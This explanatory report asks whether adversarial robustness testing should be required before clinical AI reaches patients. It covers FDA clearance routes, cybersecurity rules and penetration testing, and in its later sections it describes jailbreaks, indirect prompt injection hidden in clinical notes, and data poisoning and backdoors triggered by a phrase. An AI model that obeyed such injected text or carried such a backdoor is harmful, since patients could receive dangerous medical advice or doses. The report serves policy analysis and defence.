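# Should adversarial robustness testing be required before clinical AI reaches patients?

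## What clinical AI is and how medical devices get to market

Clinical AI is artificial intelligence that clinicians or patients use to diagnose or treat illness, decide how urgently someone needs care (triage), or get advice. It includes software that hospitals buy as a medical device and chatbots on phones. Most medical devices must pass a check before their makers may sell them. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) runs that check. If a device connects to the internet, the FDA expects its maker to work out who might attack it and to try breaking into it before sale.

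People can also make an AI model fail deliberately, by choosing its inputs or tampering with its training data so that it gives a wrong or dangerous answer. Adversarial robustness is how well a model keeps giving acceptable outputs under these attacks. The question is whether testing for it, by attacking the model on purpose, should be required before clinical AI reaches patients.

### Three kinds of product

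The simplest clinical AI reads images. Paige Prostate Detect, for example, helps pathologists read digitised slides of prostate biopsies. IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026) describes it as the first AI software authorised by the FDA for that task. The model in such a device does one task with one type of image, and a specialist looks at the same slide.

UpDoc, a prescription app for adults with type 2 diabetes who take insulin, is another kind of device, one built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply). The doctor first enters a treatment plan that specifies the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the target blood glucose and the rules for adjusting the dose. The patient then tells the app, by speaking or typing, about glucose readings, meals, symptoms and doses taken. Software in the cloud calculates the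 next dose from the doctor's rules, by default changing it by no more than 20% either way. If the patient reports a symptom that the plan does not cover, the app locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention.

According to the company, language models handle the conversation, while fixed rules set the dose. The language models can still cause harm. *First FDA-Cleared AI Agent and LLM Enabled Device Confirmed* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that prepares FDA submissions, argues that the main risk is the model failing to extract the right facts and pass them on, more than inventing a dose. If a patient says that her glucose is 70 and the model records 170, the rules will use the wrong number to set her dose.

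ChatGPT, made by OpenAI, is a familiar general-purpose chatbot. Its developers trained the underlying model for many tasks, not just medicine, but people ask it about their health. It doesn't follow a plan set by a doctor, and the conversation isn't limited to a list of permitted symptoms. Such chatbots currently fall outside the FDA's purview, the trade publication MedTech Dive reports, because a product's legal status as a device depends on its intended use. Intended use means what the maker offers the product for, judged from its claims, labels and design.

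Products of both kinds can use the same model. A general-purpose model that companies build other products on is called a foundation model. Innolitics cites 2024 press reports that UpDoc was then using several models, including OpenAI's GPT-4. The FDA's public files don't identify the model in the version that patients use now.

### How many devices, and how many users

The FDA publishes a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Mesko (2026), in *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 of them in September 2026. Radiology accounts for 1,230, about three in four, and cardiovascular medicine is second with 154. The FDA authorised 335 of these devices in 2025, up from 18 in 2016.

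Figures for chatbots are less complete because no regulator records what people ask them. The clearest figures concern mental health. OpenAI disclosed in October 2025 that more than a million people a week talk to ChatGPT about suicide, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *The FDA Cleared Its First Patient-Facing LLM*. William Agnew, a researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, told an FDA advisory committee in 2025 about a study in which nearly a quarter of language-model users reported using one for their mental health. Neither figure includes people who ask only about something like a rash or a drug interaction, so both understate total health use by an unknown amount.

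### Is a device with generative AI already on the US market?

Sources disagree on whether the FDA has authorised any device that uses generative AI, the family of models that produce new text, images or sound, including language models. A spokesperson for the Department of Health and Human Services, the FDA's parent department, told MedTech Dive that the agency had not yet done so. Mesko says the same as of September 2026. In August, MedTech Dive had written only that most authorised AI devices do not use generative AI. However, Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes UpDoc as a language-model product that the FDA has already cleared, under file number K253281.

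The FDA's files settle much of the dispute. Its database entry for that number, *510(k) Premarket Notification*, classifies UpDoc as a drug dose calculator and lists a decision date of 23 December 2025. The clearance letter from that day (FDA, 2025) allows the company to market the device. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* describes a "Conversation Service (UpDoc Agent)" and a separate "Clinical Service". It also commits the company to keeping the dosing logic deterministic in later versions, so that the same inputs always produce the same dose.

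The files do not mention a language model. That claim comes from the company, UpDoc (2026), which announced on 25 June that it had FDA clearance for the first software device to use "patient-facing large language models". Innolitics could not tell at the time whether the announcement concerned K253281 or a newer clearance, but by August it was treating the announced device and K253281 as the same product. Steptoe also ties the announcement to the December decision.

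UpDoc, a conversational insulin device, has been allowed on the US market since December 2025 and, if its maker describes it correctly, uses a language model to hold its conversations. The official count of "none" probably reflects how the FDA counts. The FDA compiles its AI list mainly by searching devices' public summaries for AI-related terms, and warns that the list is not comprehensive. UpDoc's decision summary contains no such term, so a count that starts from the list could easily miss it.

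In an earlier executive summary, the FDA reserved the label for devices in which generative AI is integral to the output or functionality. Fixed rules set UpDoc's insulin doses, so the agency may also think the device doesn't qualify. The FDA has not said so publicly, and this reading is a little strained because conversation is one of the main ways patients use the device.

### Getting permission to sell

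Premarket review is the check a device must pass before its maker may sell it. Its strictness depends mostly on the device's risk. US law sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and there are three routes to market.

Nearly all AI devices (1,553 of 1,614, by Mesko's count) take the route known as 510(k), named after a section of the device statute. The sponsor, the company that submits the device and is responsible for it, must show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, which regulators call the predicate. The new device must have the same intended use as the predicate, and any technical differences must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. Regulators base their decision mainly on this comparison, often without requiring a new clinical trial.

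UpDoc's predicate, for example, was the d-Nav System, an older insulin calculator into which patients enter their readings on a keypad. UpDoc added voice and chat. The company submitted results from tests of the software, its cybersecurity and whether people could use the app safely, but no clinical testing. The FDA found the two devices substantially equivalent 85 days after receiving the file.

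If a device has no predicate and its risk is low to moderate, the sponsor can ask for De Novo classification. The FDA then judges whether general rules, plus any special ones for that type of device, give reasonable assurance that it is safe and effective. The agency aims to decide within 150 review days, according to IntuitionLabs. If the request succeeds, later 510(k) applicants can use the device as a predicate. Forty AI devices have come through De Novo.

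Premarket approval (PMA) is for high-risk devices. The sponsor must supply clinical evidence of safety and effectiveness, often from trials, rather than rely on a comparison with an existing device. The need for this evidence makes the route expensive. Only 21 AI devices have taken it.

Authorisation therefore means different things for different devices, and it seldom means that anyone has measured whether patients do better. Lunde (2026, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*) searched trial registries and published papers for every AI device the FDA had authorised by early December 2025. Of the 1,357 devices, 34 had a link to a registered prospective trial, and for three, researchers had evaluated outcomes such as death, illness or hospital readmission.

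Software also changes after it goes on sale. Along with a device, the FDA can approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the maker may make later without a new submission, as long as each one passes tests named in the plan. UpDoc's plan covers new languages, new insulin products and new ways of entering data. A newer pilot programme, TEMPO, exempts companies from premarket authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, provides cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

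In the European Union, the maker of a device above the lowest risk class generally takes its technical documents to a notified body rather than to a single agency like the FDA. Notified bodies are independent certification organisations that national authorities designate and supervise. The notified body examines the documents and the maker's quality system. If it is satisfied, it issues a certificate, and the maker can then put the CE mark on the device and sell it across the Union. For most devices in the lowest class, the maker declares compliance itself.

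The United Kingdom's regulator, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency, oversees a similar arrangement in Great Britain, where the certifiers are called approved bodies. Aboy and Minssen observe in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing* that most developed jurisdictions regulate devices much as the US or Europe does.

### What "required" can mean

A precondition is a rule that makers must satisfy before releasing a product, unlike a duty that begins once the product is in use. Preconditions can come from sources with very different levels of authority.

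A statute is a law passed by a legislature, and a regulation is a rule that an agency writes under powers a statute gives it. Device makers must obey both. For example, according to UpDoc's clearance letter, if the company made a major change outside its approved plan without a new submission, it would violate a federal statute, the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, through "adulteration and misbranding."

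Guidance is the regulator's published, non-binding advice on how to meet such obligations. A sponsor may choose another method, but most of the pressure to follow guidance comes from having to persuade a reviewer who has it in mind. UpDoc's cybersecurity testing and user testing each followed an FDA guidance document. A proposal to "require" adversarial testing of clinical AI could therefore mean a new legal duty or a paragraph of guidance that sponsors would be unwise to ignore. A discussion paper is weaker than either. FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, issued in August 2026 to collect comments, is one example and is neither draft nor final guidance.

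### The argument for compulsory testing

The case starts from an analogy with connected devices, but the analogy alone is not enough. A regulator could accept it and still decline to act, perhaps because current rules already do the job or because the tests would cost more than they are worth. To reach the conclusion that clinical AI should have to undergo deliberate attack before release, the argument needs seven premises:

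1. Regulators already expect makers to have connected devices attacked on purpose before sale.
2. Hostile input to a model is the same kind of hazard.
3. Existing rules do not already cover that hazard.
4. Such attacks work and could injure patients.
5. Device law can reach the products concerned.
6. A test before release would reduce the risk at acceptable cost.
7. Some party is able to carry out the test.

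## What regulators ask of connected devices: threat models and penetration tests

The first premise of the argument is that regulators already expect makers to have their connected devices deliberately attacked before sale. A threat model is a written account of who might attack a system, how, and to what effect, and what counters each attack. A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into the product to find weaknesses that a real attacker could exploit. In the United States, the expectation comes from both a statute and FDA guidance, but only the guidance mentions threat models or penetration tests.

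### What the statute requires

Congress added section 524B to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act in December 2022, and it took effect on 29 March 2023. The section applies to "cyber devices". The U.S. Code's *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices* defines these as devices that include software validated, installed or authorised by the sponsor, can connect to the internet, and have technological features, also validated, installed or authorised by the sponsor, that could be vulnerable to cybersecurity threats.

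FDA's *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) applies the second condition broadly, to any device that can connect, whether or not the maker intended it to. A USB port is enough, even if technicians use it only for a few minutes during servicing. Bluetooth also counts, as does the magnetic link between an implant and the programmer that a clinician holds near it.

The sponsor of a cyber device has three main duties:

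- It must submit a plan to monitor, identify and address vulnerabilities that come to light after sale, including a procedure for coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw and the maker agree on how to make it public.
- It must design and maintain processes that give "reasonable assurance" that the device and related systems are secure. It must also release patches, on a regular cycle for known unacceptable vulnerabilities and as soon as possible for critical ones.
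- It must supply a software bill of materials, which lists the commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components in the product. When someone finds a flaw in a widely used component, the list shows which devices contain it.

Section 524B does not mention threat modelling or penetration testing, so a company could in principle provide "reasonable assurance" in some other way. But Congress let the Secretary of Health and Human Services add requirements by regulation. The FDA could therefore make penetration testing of cyber devices a legal requirement without a new act of Congress, though it notes that it has no obligation to use this power.

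Section 524B applies to anyone who files a 510(k), a De Novo request or a PMA application for a cyber device, including the maker of an older device when a modification needs a new filing. The FDA asks for less paperwork when a change is unlikely to affect security, and its examples include a new algorithm that leaves the software's structure and connections unchanged. Section 524B doesn't cover a connected device that is exempt from premarket submission, although the FDA's recommendations still do. Neither applies to a chatbot that isn't legally a device.

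Failure to meet the second duty, on secure processes and patches, is a "prohibited act" under the statute. The remedies include court injunctions and seizure, according to *From QMSR to the EU CRA*, an article by Medcrypt, which sells security products to device makers. For most companies, the more immediate worry is that the FDA can deny authorisation over poor cybersecurity, as the law firm Morgan Lewis notes in *From Vulnerability to Violation* (2025). The article adds that a maker that misrepresents its devices' security could face financial penalties under the False Claims Act, which prosecutors use against companies that obtain government money through false claims.

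### What goes into a threat model

The FDA issued the current guidance on 3 February 2026, replacing a version from June 2025. It is nonbinding, like other FDA guidance. The amount of work it recommends depends on the device's cybersecurity risk. For example, a simple thermometer with no connections needs few security controls, but one whose readings another machine uses to control treatment needs many more.

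The FDA recommends that makers build the threat model throughout the design process and cover the whole system around the device, including update servers, hospital networks and other connected products. The model should identify risks and the measures against them. It should also cover stages that an ordinary safety analysis might miss: the supply chain, manufacturing, installation, maintenance and retirement.

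The maker also has to write down its assumptions, and the FDA supplies one of them. It calls hospital networks "inherently hostile" and says makers should assume that an adversary controls the network and can alter, drop and replay messages. The device therefore has to be safe even if the hospital's firewall fails to keep attackers out.

Device makers use the threat model to assess risk. Engineers assessing safety usually estimate how badly a fault could hurt someone and how likely it is, using data such as how often a valve sticks. Nobody can estimate from past data how often someone will attack a particular pump, so instead of likelihood the FDA asks makers to rate exploitability, meaning how feasible an attack is and what technical means it takes.

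The difference changes decisions about ordinary bugs. Suppose a monitor freezes when two rare events coincide. In normal use this might happen once in several years, and an engineer could reasonably leave the bug unfixed. But an attacker who learns about it can cause both events together and freeze the monitor whenever he likes. The FDA gives a general version of this example. It similarly concludes that if a tester exploits a weakness during a penetration test, real attackers will probably find it easier to exploit as the device ages.

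Makers who ignore probability may spend money on attacks that never come, but the FDA gives them some flexibility. Before sale, a maker may either assume the worst case and add controls to match, or justify a more moderate rating that will hold for the device's whole life. The severity of the possible harm also counts. However, the maker can't argue that an easy and dangerous attack is acceptable because nobody has tried it yet.

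The FDA presents each of two standards as a possible way to meet part of its recommendations, and it accepts other methods. The American standard ANSI/AAMI SW96 sets requirements for managing security risks and links that work to the usual process for managing safety risks, so that a fix for one doesn't create a problem for the other. The international standard IEC 81001-5-1 covers security activities across the life of health software.

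### Four diagrams and four kinds of test

A reviewer can't judge a threat model without knowing how the system fits together, so the FDA asks for at least four "views", each with diagrams and explanatory text. The global system view shows the device and everything it connects to. The multi-patient harm view explains how the system would withstand an attack on many devices at once, such as one that restarts every bedside monitor on a ward and leaves the nurses without readings. The updatability and patchability view follows a software update from the maker's server to the device, including the parts of the route that the maker doesn't control. Security use case views cover each function through which a break-in could affect safety, such as programming the device, sounding an alarm or delivering treatment.

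The FDA then recommends four kinds of test:

| Test | What the maker does |
|---|---|
| Security requirements | Shows that each security feature in the design exists and works |
| Threat mitigation | Shows that the controls stop the attacks in the threat model |
| Vulnerability testing | Searches for weaknesses, for example by scanning for known flaws, analysing the code, and fuzz testing, which means feeding the device malformed or unexpected data |
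| Penetration testing | Has people try to discover weaknesses and exploit them |

The first two tests check what the designers thought of. Vulnerability testing goes further, but much of it relies on automated tools that look for known faults. A penetration tester can combine several minor flaws into one serious attack or notice a false assumption in the design.

The FDA asks that a penetration test report describe the testers' independence and technical expertise, along with the test's scope, duration, methods, and results. Each helps a reviewer decide how much weight to give a clean result. For example, a clean result from a two-day test of only the phone app, run by the app's own developers, would be weak evidence that the whole product is secure.

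Testers may work for the maker, but the maker has to report how independent they are from the developers. The FDA adds that third-party testers may sometimes be necessary so that the maker deals properly with what they find. If a third party did the work, the maker should hand over the original report, not a summary. The maker should also give its own assessment of the findings and explain why it left any unfixed or postponed the fix. For postponed fixes, the FDA asks for a timetable and for whether and when devices already in use will get the update.

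Testing continues after release, at intervals that suit the risk. The FDA gives "annually" as an example.

### An insulin pump, from threat to test

A hypothetical wearable insulin pump receives glucose readings from a sensor by radio, and the patient orders extra doses from a phone app. Tampering with such a pump is a realistic hazard. FDA's *Cybersecurity* web page, which collects the agency's security alerts, includes a 2022 warning about Medtronic's MiniMed 600 series. An unauthorised person nearby could gain access to the pump while it was pairing with another component and make it deliver too much or too little insulin.

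One threat to an insulin pump is a replayed command. For example, a patient might use a phone to order 5 units of insulin before lunch, while someone at the next table records the radio message to the pump and sends it three more times. If the pump obeys every copy, the patient receives 20 units, which could cause dangerously low blood sugar. Encryption alone doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can resend a valid command without reading it.

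To exploit the weakness, an attacker needs suitable radio equipment and some skill, and must be within range. In its assessment, the maker would weigh these requirements against the harm, which is severe. The lack of any known attack on this pump would not lower the rating.

The FDA suggests an anti-replay measure for such cases. The app puts a new number in every command and protects the whole message with a cryptographic code that only the paired phone can produce. The pump stores the numbers it has received and rejects any command that repeats one. If an attacker changes the number in a copied command, the code no longer matches.

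The maker now has a testable requirement that the pump act on each command no more than once. An engineer records a valid command, sends it again and checks that no insulin flows. In fuzz testing, the engineer also sends commands with missing numbers, impossible doses or too many characters to see whether any of them makes the pump malfunction.

A penetration tester does not assume that the design is sound. She might take out the battery and find that restarting the pump erases its record of old numbers, so it accepts yesterday's commands again even though the anti-replay measure passed its own test. The maker then moves the record to permanent memory, repeats the tests and adds the finding to the risk assessment. A reviewer should be able to use the documents to trace the threat to its control and the control to its test.

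Other threats to the same pump need their own chains:

| Attack | Control | Test |
|---|---|---|
| A transmitter poses as the glucose sensor and sends false high readings | The pump accepts readings only with cryptographic proof that they came from the paired sensor | Send readings from an unpaired transmitter, and altered copies of real ones |
| Someone with the patient's password tries to raise the maximum dose | Patient accounts cannot change limits that a clinician has set | Log in as the patient and send the clinician's commands |
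| An attacker swaps a software update for a doctored one | The pump installs only updates that carry the maker's digital signature | Offer it unsigned, altered and out-of-date updates |

### How voluntary the tests are in practice

A nonbinding recommendation can still determine whether a product reaches the market. In a 510(k) review, the FDA checks whether a new device carries security risks that its predicate did not. The guidance gives the example of alarm software for a central nursing station that lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat. Reviewers may ask for more data, and if the data are inadequate, the FDA "would likely" find the device not substantially equivalent, which would prevent its sale by that route.

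Section 524B strengthened the position of FDA reviewers. Chris Reed, who directs cybersecurity policy for regulatory affairs at the device maker Medtronic, described the change at an industry conference (Craven, 2025, *MedCon*). He said that before the law changed, the FDA had to connect a security concern to the device's safety or effectiveness, which was often difficult. Now, he said, the FDA can object to bad cybersecurity on its own, and the company has to fix the problem.

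The FDA's bluntest tool is refusing to accept a submission. It set out its refusal policy for cyber devices in March 2023, in guidance announced in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2023). Since a grace period ended on 1 October 2023, the FDA has expected submissions to contain the information that section 524B requires. Refusal now seems less important than it sounds, though, because electronic submissions go through a technical screening instead of the refuse-to-accept checklist, according to Espinosa's *12 Reasons the FDA Rejects Cybersecurity Submissions*.

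Most of the pressure comes later, in letters requesting additional information, which the industry calls deficiency letters. Medcrypt explains that such a letter puts a 510(k) review on hold until the sponsor answers, and that the sponsor has up to 180 days to do so. A hold of several months is a serious penalty for a small company waiting to sell its only product.

The most detailed account of these letters is Espinosa's *Top FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies*. Espinosa runs Blue Goat Cyber, a consultancy that helps device makers with FDA submissions. The firm read more than 30 letters it had handled up to August 2026 and calculated the share that raised each issue. Security and penetration testing came up in 70% of them and threat models in 40%. Reviewers rejected automated vulnerability scans submitted as penetration tests and objected to reports that did not state the testers' independence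 or the scope or duration of the testing.

In one letter, reviewers rejected a device maker's risk-based justification for doing no penetration test on a wireless, cloud-connected device. The maker was free to choose another method, but in this case it could not skip testing altogether.

The threat models in the sample were more often incomplete than absent. Some did not assume a hostile network, while others omitted updates, decommissioning or threats specific to AI. In 30% of the letters, reviewers objected that the maker had rated likelihood instead of exploitability. Reviewers also challenged makers' claims that screws, enclosures and trained staff offered protection.

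These percentages describe letters with cybersecurity content that one firm's clients received, so they don't measure how often the FDA raises testing across all submissions. The firm also gains if makers find the letters alarming. But other accounts support the firm's general picture. Innolitics' *How to Avoid 14 Common FDA Cybersecurity Deficiencies* (2024) quotes FDA objections to threat models that did not cover all relevant sources of threat, and to missing fuzz and penetration tests. At the conference that Craven covered, Eric Henry of the law firm King & Spalding said that reviewers who can't clearly see all four architecture views will issue a deficiency.

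At the same conference, however, Axel Wirth of Medcrypt told makers that reviewers' checklists may miss what is particular about a product, and that companies can push back. Reed said that Medtronic had sometimes persuaded the FDA to see a situation differently. Many of the disputes they described were about documents that reviewers had failed to find or that contradicted one another. Neither man described a connected device that reached the market without a penetration test.

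FDA reviewers asked for security evidence even before section 524B existed. PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI* summarises an earlier report by the health department's inspector general, which found that reviewers often requested more information when cybersecurity documents fell short. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) advises companies to check that their practices meet the FDA's expectations.

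The first premise is therefore true for the United States, if "expect" is used in its ordinary sense. Makers have a legal duty to provide reasonable assurance of security, and reviewers treat a penetration test as the normal way to show it for a connected device, although no statute requires one.

Regulators also made penetration testing a practical condition of sale years before the field agreed on what a good test involved. The Medical Device Innovation Consortium (MDIC), a partnership between government agencies and industry, published a guide to penetration testing in June 2026, written in close collaboration with FDA cybersecurity experts. Until then, MDIC says, the industry had no consistent, widely accepted approach, and makers relied on a patchwork of methods from different vendors. Two companies could both report a penetration test after doing quite different amounts of work.

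### Europe and the United Kingdom

EU law also combines a general legal duty with more specific guidance. The safety requirements in Annex I of the Medical Device Regulation, Regulation (EU) 2017/745, oblige makers to develop software according to the state of the art, taking account of risk management, "including information security", and of verification and validation. Makers must specify the minimum security measures the software needs to run as intended, including protection against unauthorised access. They must also protect the device, as far as possible, against unauthorised access that could stop it working properly. Unlike section 524B, the regulation doesn't limit these duties to a separate category of cyber device.

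Annex I does not mention penetration tests. They appear in MDCG 2019-16, cybersecurity guidance from the Medical Device Coordination Group, which is made up of the member states' authorities. The group treats testing as the main way to verify security and lists penetration testing, fuzz testing, vulnerability scanning and tests of security features as possible methods. Like the FDA's guidance, the document isn't legally binding.

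The phrase "state of the art" gives such documents some force, because a notified body examining a maker's file can ask why the maker did less than current good practice. IEC 81001-5-1 is a natural reference for that practice, and it includes the same four kinds of test that the FDA recommends, including penetration testing. A European maker may therefore face much the same questions as an American one, although notified bodies may differ in how strictly they judge the answers.

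The United Kingdom's Medical Devices Regulations 2002, which apply in Great Britain, are less specific about cybersecurity. They are based on older EU directives, and their software clause requires validation according to the state of the art but doesn't mention information security. In 2022 the government announced plans to add cybersecurity requirements. Great Britain also accepts devices with the CE mark, so many products on sale there have already gone through the European process.

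### Have the rules made devices safer?

There is little direct evidence on whether section 524B has reduced patient injuries. The FDA has published security alerts about medical devices since 2013, covering pacemakers, infusion pumps, patient monitors and laboratory instruments. It knows of no patient injuries or deaths from cybersecurity incidents related to the alerts on its list, and no deliberate targeting of a device in clinical use. If there were no known injuries before section 524B, the section can't have reduced the known number.

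This could mean that the danger is small, or that people miss the harm when it happens. If an attacker caused an insulin overdose, doctors would probably suspect a dosing mistake first, and many older devices keep no records that could reveal the attack. Attacks can also affect devices they don't specifically target. The WannaCry ransomware of 2017, which the FDA cites in its guidance, spread from computer to computer and affected hospital systems and medical devices around the world.

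Flaws that outsiders found after sale make a stronger case for testing devices beforehand. In 2016, an independent research firm identified weaknesses in St. Jude Medical's pacemakers, and Abbott, which had taken over the company, released a software fix the following year. For other devices, a software fix was not enough. In 2019, the FDA advised patients to replace certain MiniMed insulin pumps with better-protected models. In 2021, Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps would need hardware changes to close security holes. These cases show that deliberately attacking devices uncovers flaws their makers missed, and that some flaws are expensive to repair once patients and hospitals have the devices. However, testing before sale might not have caught the same flaws.

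We learn little about testing from enforcement either. In January 2026 the FDA published a warning letter to Beta Bionics, which makes an insulin pump. Medcrypt believes it is the first public warning letter to cite a cybersecurity-related failure. The company had already fixed the vulnerability with a software update, but it had not reported the fix within ten working days, as a rule separate from section 524B requires. That was the cybersecurity-related violation. *FDA cites companies for CGMP, marketing authorization, and clinical trial violations* (Al-Faruque, 2026) reports that the letter also covered other matters, including manufacturing practice and the reporting of device problems.

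Companies seem to have become better at satisfying reviewers. Reed said in 2025 that deficiencies had become the exception for Medtronic after it began giving the FDA a table showing where to find each document. Having fewer deficiencies reflects better paperwork, and perhaps better engineering behind it, but doesn't measure safety.

A better test would compare devices that the FDA reviewed before and after March 2023, counting the serious vulnerabilities that outsiders later found in each group and adjusting for the devices' age and complexity. No such comparison seems to be public. Some of the relevant data exists, because the FDA asks makers to track what share of identified vulnerabilities they patch, how long each patch takes to produce, and how long it then takes to reach devices in use. Makers report these figures in premarket submissions and PMA annual reports, which are largely confidential.

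## What adversarial robustness means and how it is tested

The argument's second premise is that hostile input to a model is the same kind of hazard as a break-in, though the two seem quite different at first. Someone who breaks into an insulin pump usually exploits a mistake in its code or its radio link. An attack on a model may involve only sending it a picture or a sentence, as any patient would, and getting a wrong answer even though the software runs exactly as its engineers wrote it.

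### A worst-case measure

Researchers have an exact definition of adversarial robustness for image classifiers, models that sort pictures into classes such as "cancer" and "no cancer".

Call the image x, its correct label y and the model f. The loss, L, is a number that rises as the model's answer gets further from the correct label. The attacker adds a change, δ, to the image but may not alter any pixel by more than a set limit, ε. The worst-case loss for that image is the largest loss over all permitted changes:

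> max L(f(x + δ), y), over every δ that changes no pixel by more than ε

A model is robust if this number stays low on average over many images. *Position* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) mentions one limit on how much an image may be changed, 8 steps on a 255-step brightness scale, which people can hardly see.

Suppose a classifier labels 95 of 100 biopsy images correctly, but for 40 of those 95, some permitted change to the image would produce a wrong answer. Its accuracy is 95%, and its robust accuracy is 55%.

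Nobody can try every permitted change to an image, so attack programs search for one that makes the model fail, typically by calculating which way to shift each pixel to raise the loss. A successful search proves that the model fails on that image, but a better search might succeed where another found nothing, so a measured robust accuracy of 55% is an upper bound on the true figure.

Mathematical proofs can partly close this gap for some classifiers. In randomised smoothing, the system classifies many copies of an image, each with random noise added, and takes the most common answer. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reports that this gives provable protection against small changes to the image. The proof covers only some images in a test set, and the method somewhat reduces accuracy.

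Rando and colleagues argue that neither half of the definition carries over well to language models. A limit on the size of the change makes sense for pictures, because replacing a photo of a cat with one of a dog is not an interesting attack. But a chatbot should never recommend a lethal dose, whatever the prompt, so its attacker may send any text. There is also no formula for measuring how harmful a paragraph is.

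Researchers therefore use a looser measure. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, ask testers to specify three things: a criterion, s, for which responses count as a success for the attacker; a distribution, D, of the goals an attacker might have; and the conditions, C, such as the attacker's access and resources. The quantity of interest is then a probability:

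> P(s(response) = 1), for goals drawn from D, under conditions C

The attack success rate, the share of attempts that produce the unsafe output, estimates this probability. Because the formula no longer includes a maximum, the estimate applies only to the attackers the tester considered, and a cleverer attacker may succeed more often.

### Accuracy, noise and software flaws

Accuracy is an average over ordinary cases, so a model can score well and still have very poor robustness. For example, *Cybersecurity of Large Language Models Across the Deployment Life Cycle* (Goh, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that models trained on poisoned data score about as well on standard medical benchmarks as models trained on clean data.

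Robustness to attack can also conflict with accuracy on ordinary data. A common defence is adversarial training, in which developers add successful attacks, labelled with the correct answers, to the training data. Vassilev and colleagues say that this usually lowers accuracy on clean data. The maker of a cancer detector might have to accept a few more missed cancers among ordinary patients to protect against attacks that may never happen.

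Robustness to noise is different again, because it concerns changes in the input that aren't meant to cause harm. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that upgrades its X-ray machine. The new images look different from those in the training data, so the model may perform worse. Patients who describe the same symptom in different words pose a similar problem for a chatbot.

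A model can handle accidental variation well and still be easy to attack. If one rewording in 1,000 leads to dangerous advice, ordinary patients will seldom encounter it, but an attacker can search for it and use it every time. The same reasoning underlies the FDA's example of the freezing monitor.

Nolte and colleagues class adversarial robustness, from a technical standpoint, as one aspect of cybersecurity. But it differs from conventional software security, which relies heavily on checking who sent a message and whether anyone altered it in transit. Those checks don't help if a genuine patient logs in properly and uploads a genuine document that contains the attack.

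### What the attacker controls

The current edition of NIST's taxonomy, from March 2025, sorts attacks partly by what the attacker can control. The main cases for clinical AI are:

| Attacker's control | Attack | Clinical example |
|---|---|---|
| An image or other data that the model classifies | Adversarial example: a slight change that causes a wrong answer | An altered scan that the model labels as healthy |
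| The user's own messages | Jailbreak: an input that gets a model to drop its safety limits | A user presents a request for unsafe medical advice as fiction |
| Documents, web pages or tool results that the model reads | Indirect prompt injection: text that the model follows as an instruction | Someone hides an instruction in a clinical note that a hospital imports |
| Training data | Data poisoning: corrupt data that makes the finished model err in a chosen way | Someone plants false drug information on websites that a developer collects |
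| The model itself | Model poisoning: direct changes to the model's parameters | A hospital downloads an open model that someone has tampered with |

An attacker can combine these in a backdoor attack, where poisoned training data makes the model malfunction only when its input contains a particular trigger. Goh and colleagues cite an experiment in which 100 poisoned examples were enough to bias a language model's outputs whenever a prompt contained the trigger phrase. Ordinary testing would probably miss the problem, because testers don't know the trigger.

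The taxonomy also distinguishes attackers by their knowledge. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Black-box attacks are more realistic for most products. Testers use white-box attacks to find out how badly a model could fail. An attack developed on one model sometimes works on another.

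### How close is this to a break-in?

Indirect prompt injection is the closest match. A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text, with no reliable barrier between them. Vassilev and colleagues compare indirect prompt injection to SQL injection, in which an attacker types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Security engineers have treated SQL injection as a break-in for decades, although the attacker only fills in a form. In both attacks, an outsider gets the system to work against its user.

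Jailbreaks fit the idea of an adversarial attack less well, because the attacker is the user and may be the only person in danger. But device security already covers some attempts by authorised users to bypass limits, such as a patient trying to raise an insulin pump's maximum dose. If a chatbot's maker sets a limit for the user's safety, it seems fair to test whether users can get past it. Ordinary safety testing should cover patients who get bad advice because they worded a question unusually, since they are not attacking the system.

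Altered scans are the weakest case for requiring adversarial testing. An attacker normally needs access to the hospital's systems to alter a scan, and someone with that access could instead swap the patient's scan for another or edit the report. The FDA tells device makers to assume a hostile network, so they can't dismiss the threat on the grounds that it requires access. The main advantage of an adversarial change over those other attacks is that a radiologist who checks the image sees nothing wrong with it.

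Vassilev and colleagues give evidence that people do attack models in practice when there is money in it, though sometimes with simple methods. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks, including its face recognition, by people who wore masks or held up pictures of someone else, often to claim unemployment benefits. When researchers examined 4,600 web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify, they identified 100 adversarial examples, in which the attackers had used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring. A test built entirely on white-box mathematics could miss attacks like these.

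The premise therefore holds in the respect that matters most for safety. Someone can deliberately cause a dangerous failure, so its rarity in normal use offers little reassurance. The premise applies more strongly to language models that read outside documents than to classifiers inside a hospital's imaging system.

### One test, step by step

Suppose a company sells hospitals an AI assistant that summarises referral letters for the clinic doctor, including the patient's medicines and allergies.

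The testers begin with a threat model in which an attacker can add text to a letter before it reaches the hospital, perhaps by tampering with a template at another practice. He can't see inside the AI model, but he has bought access to the same product and can try out attacks on it.

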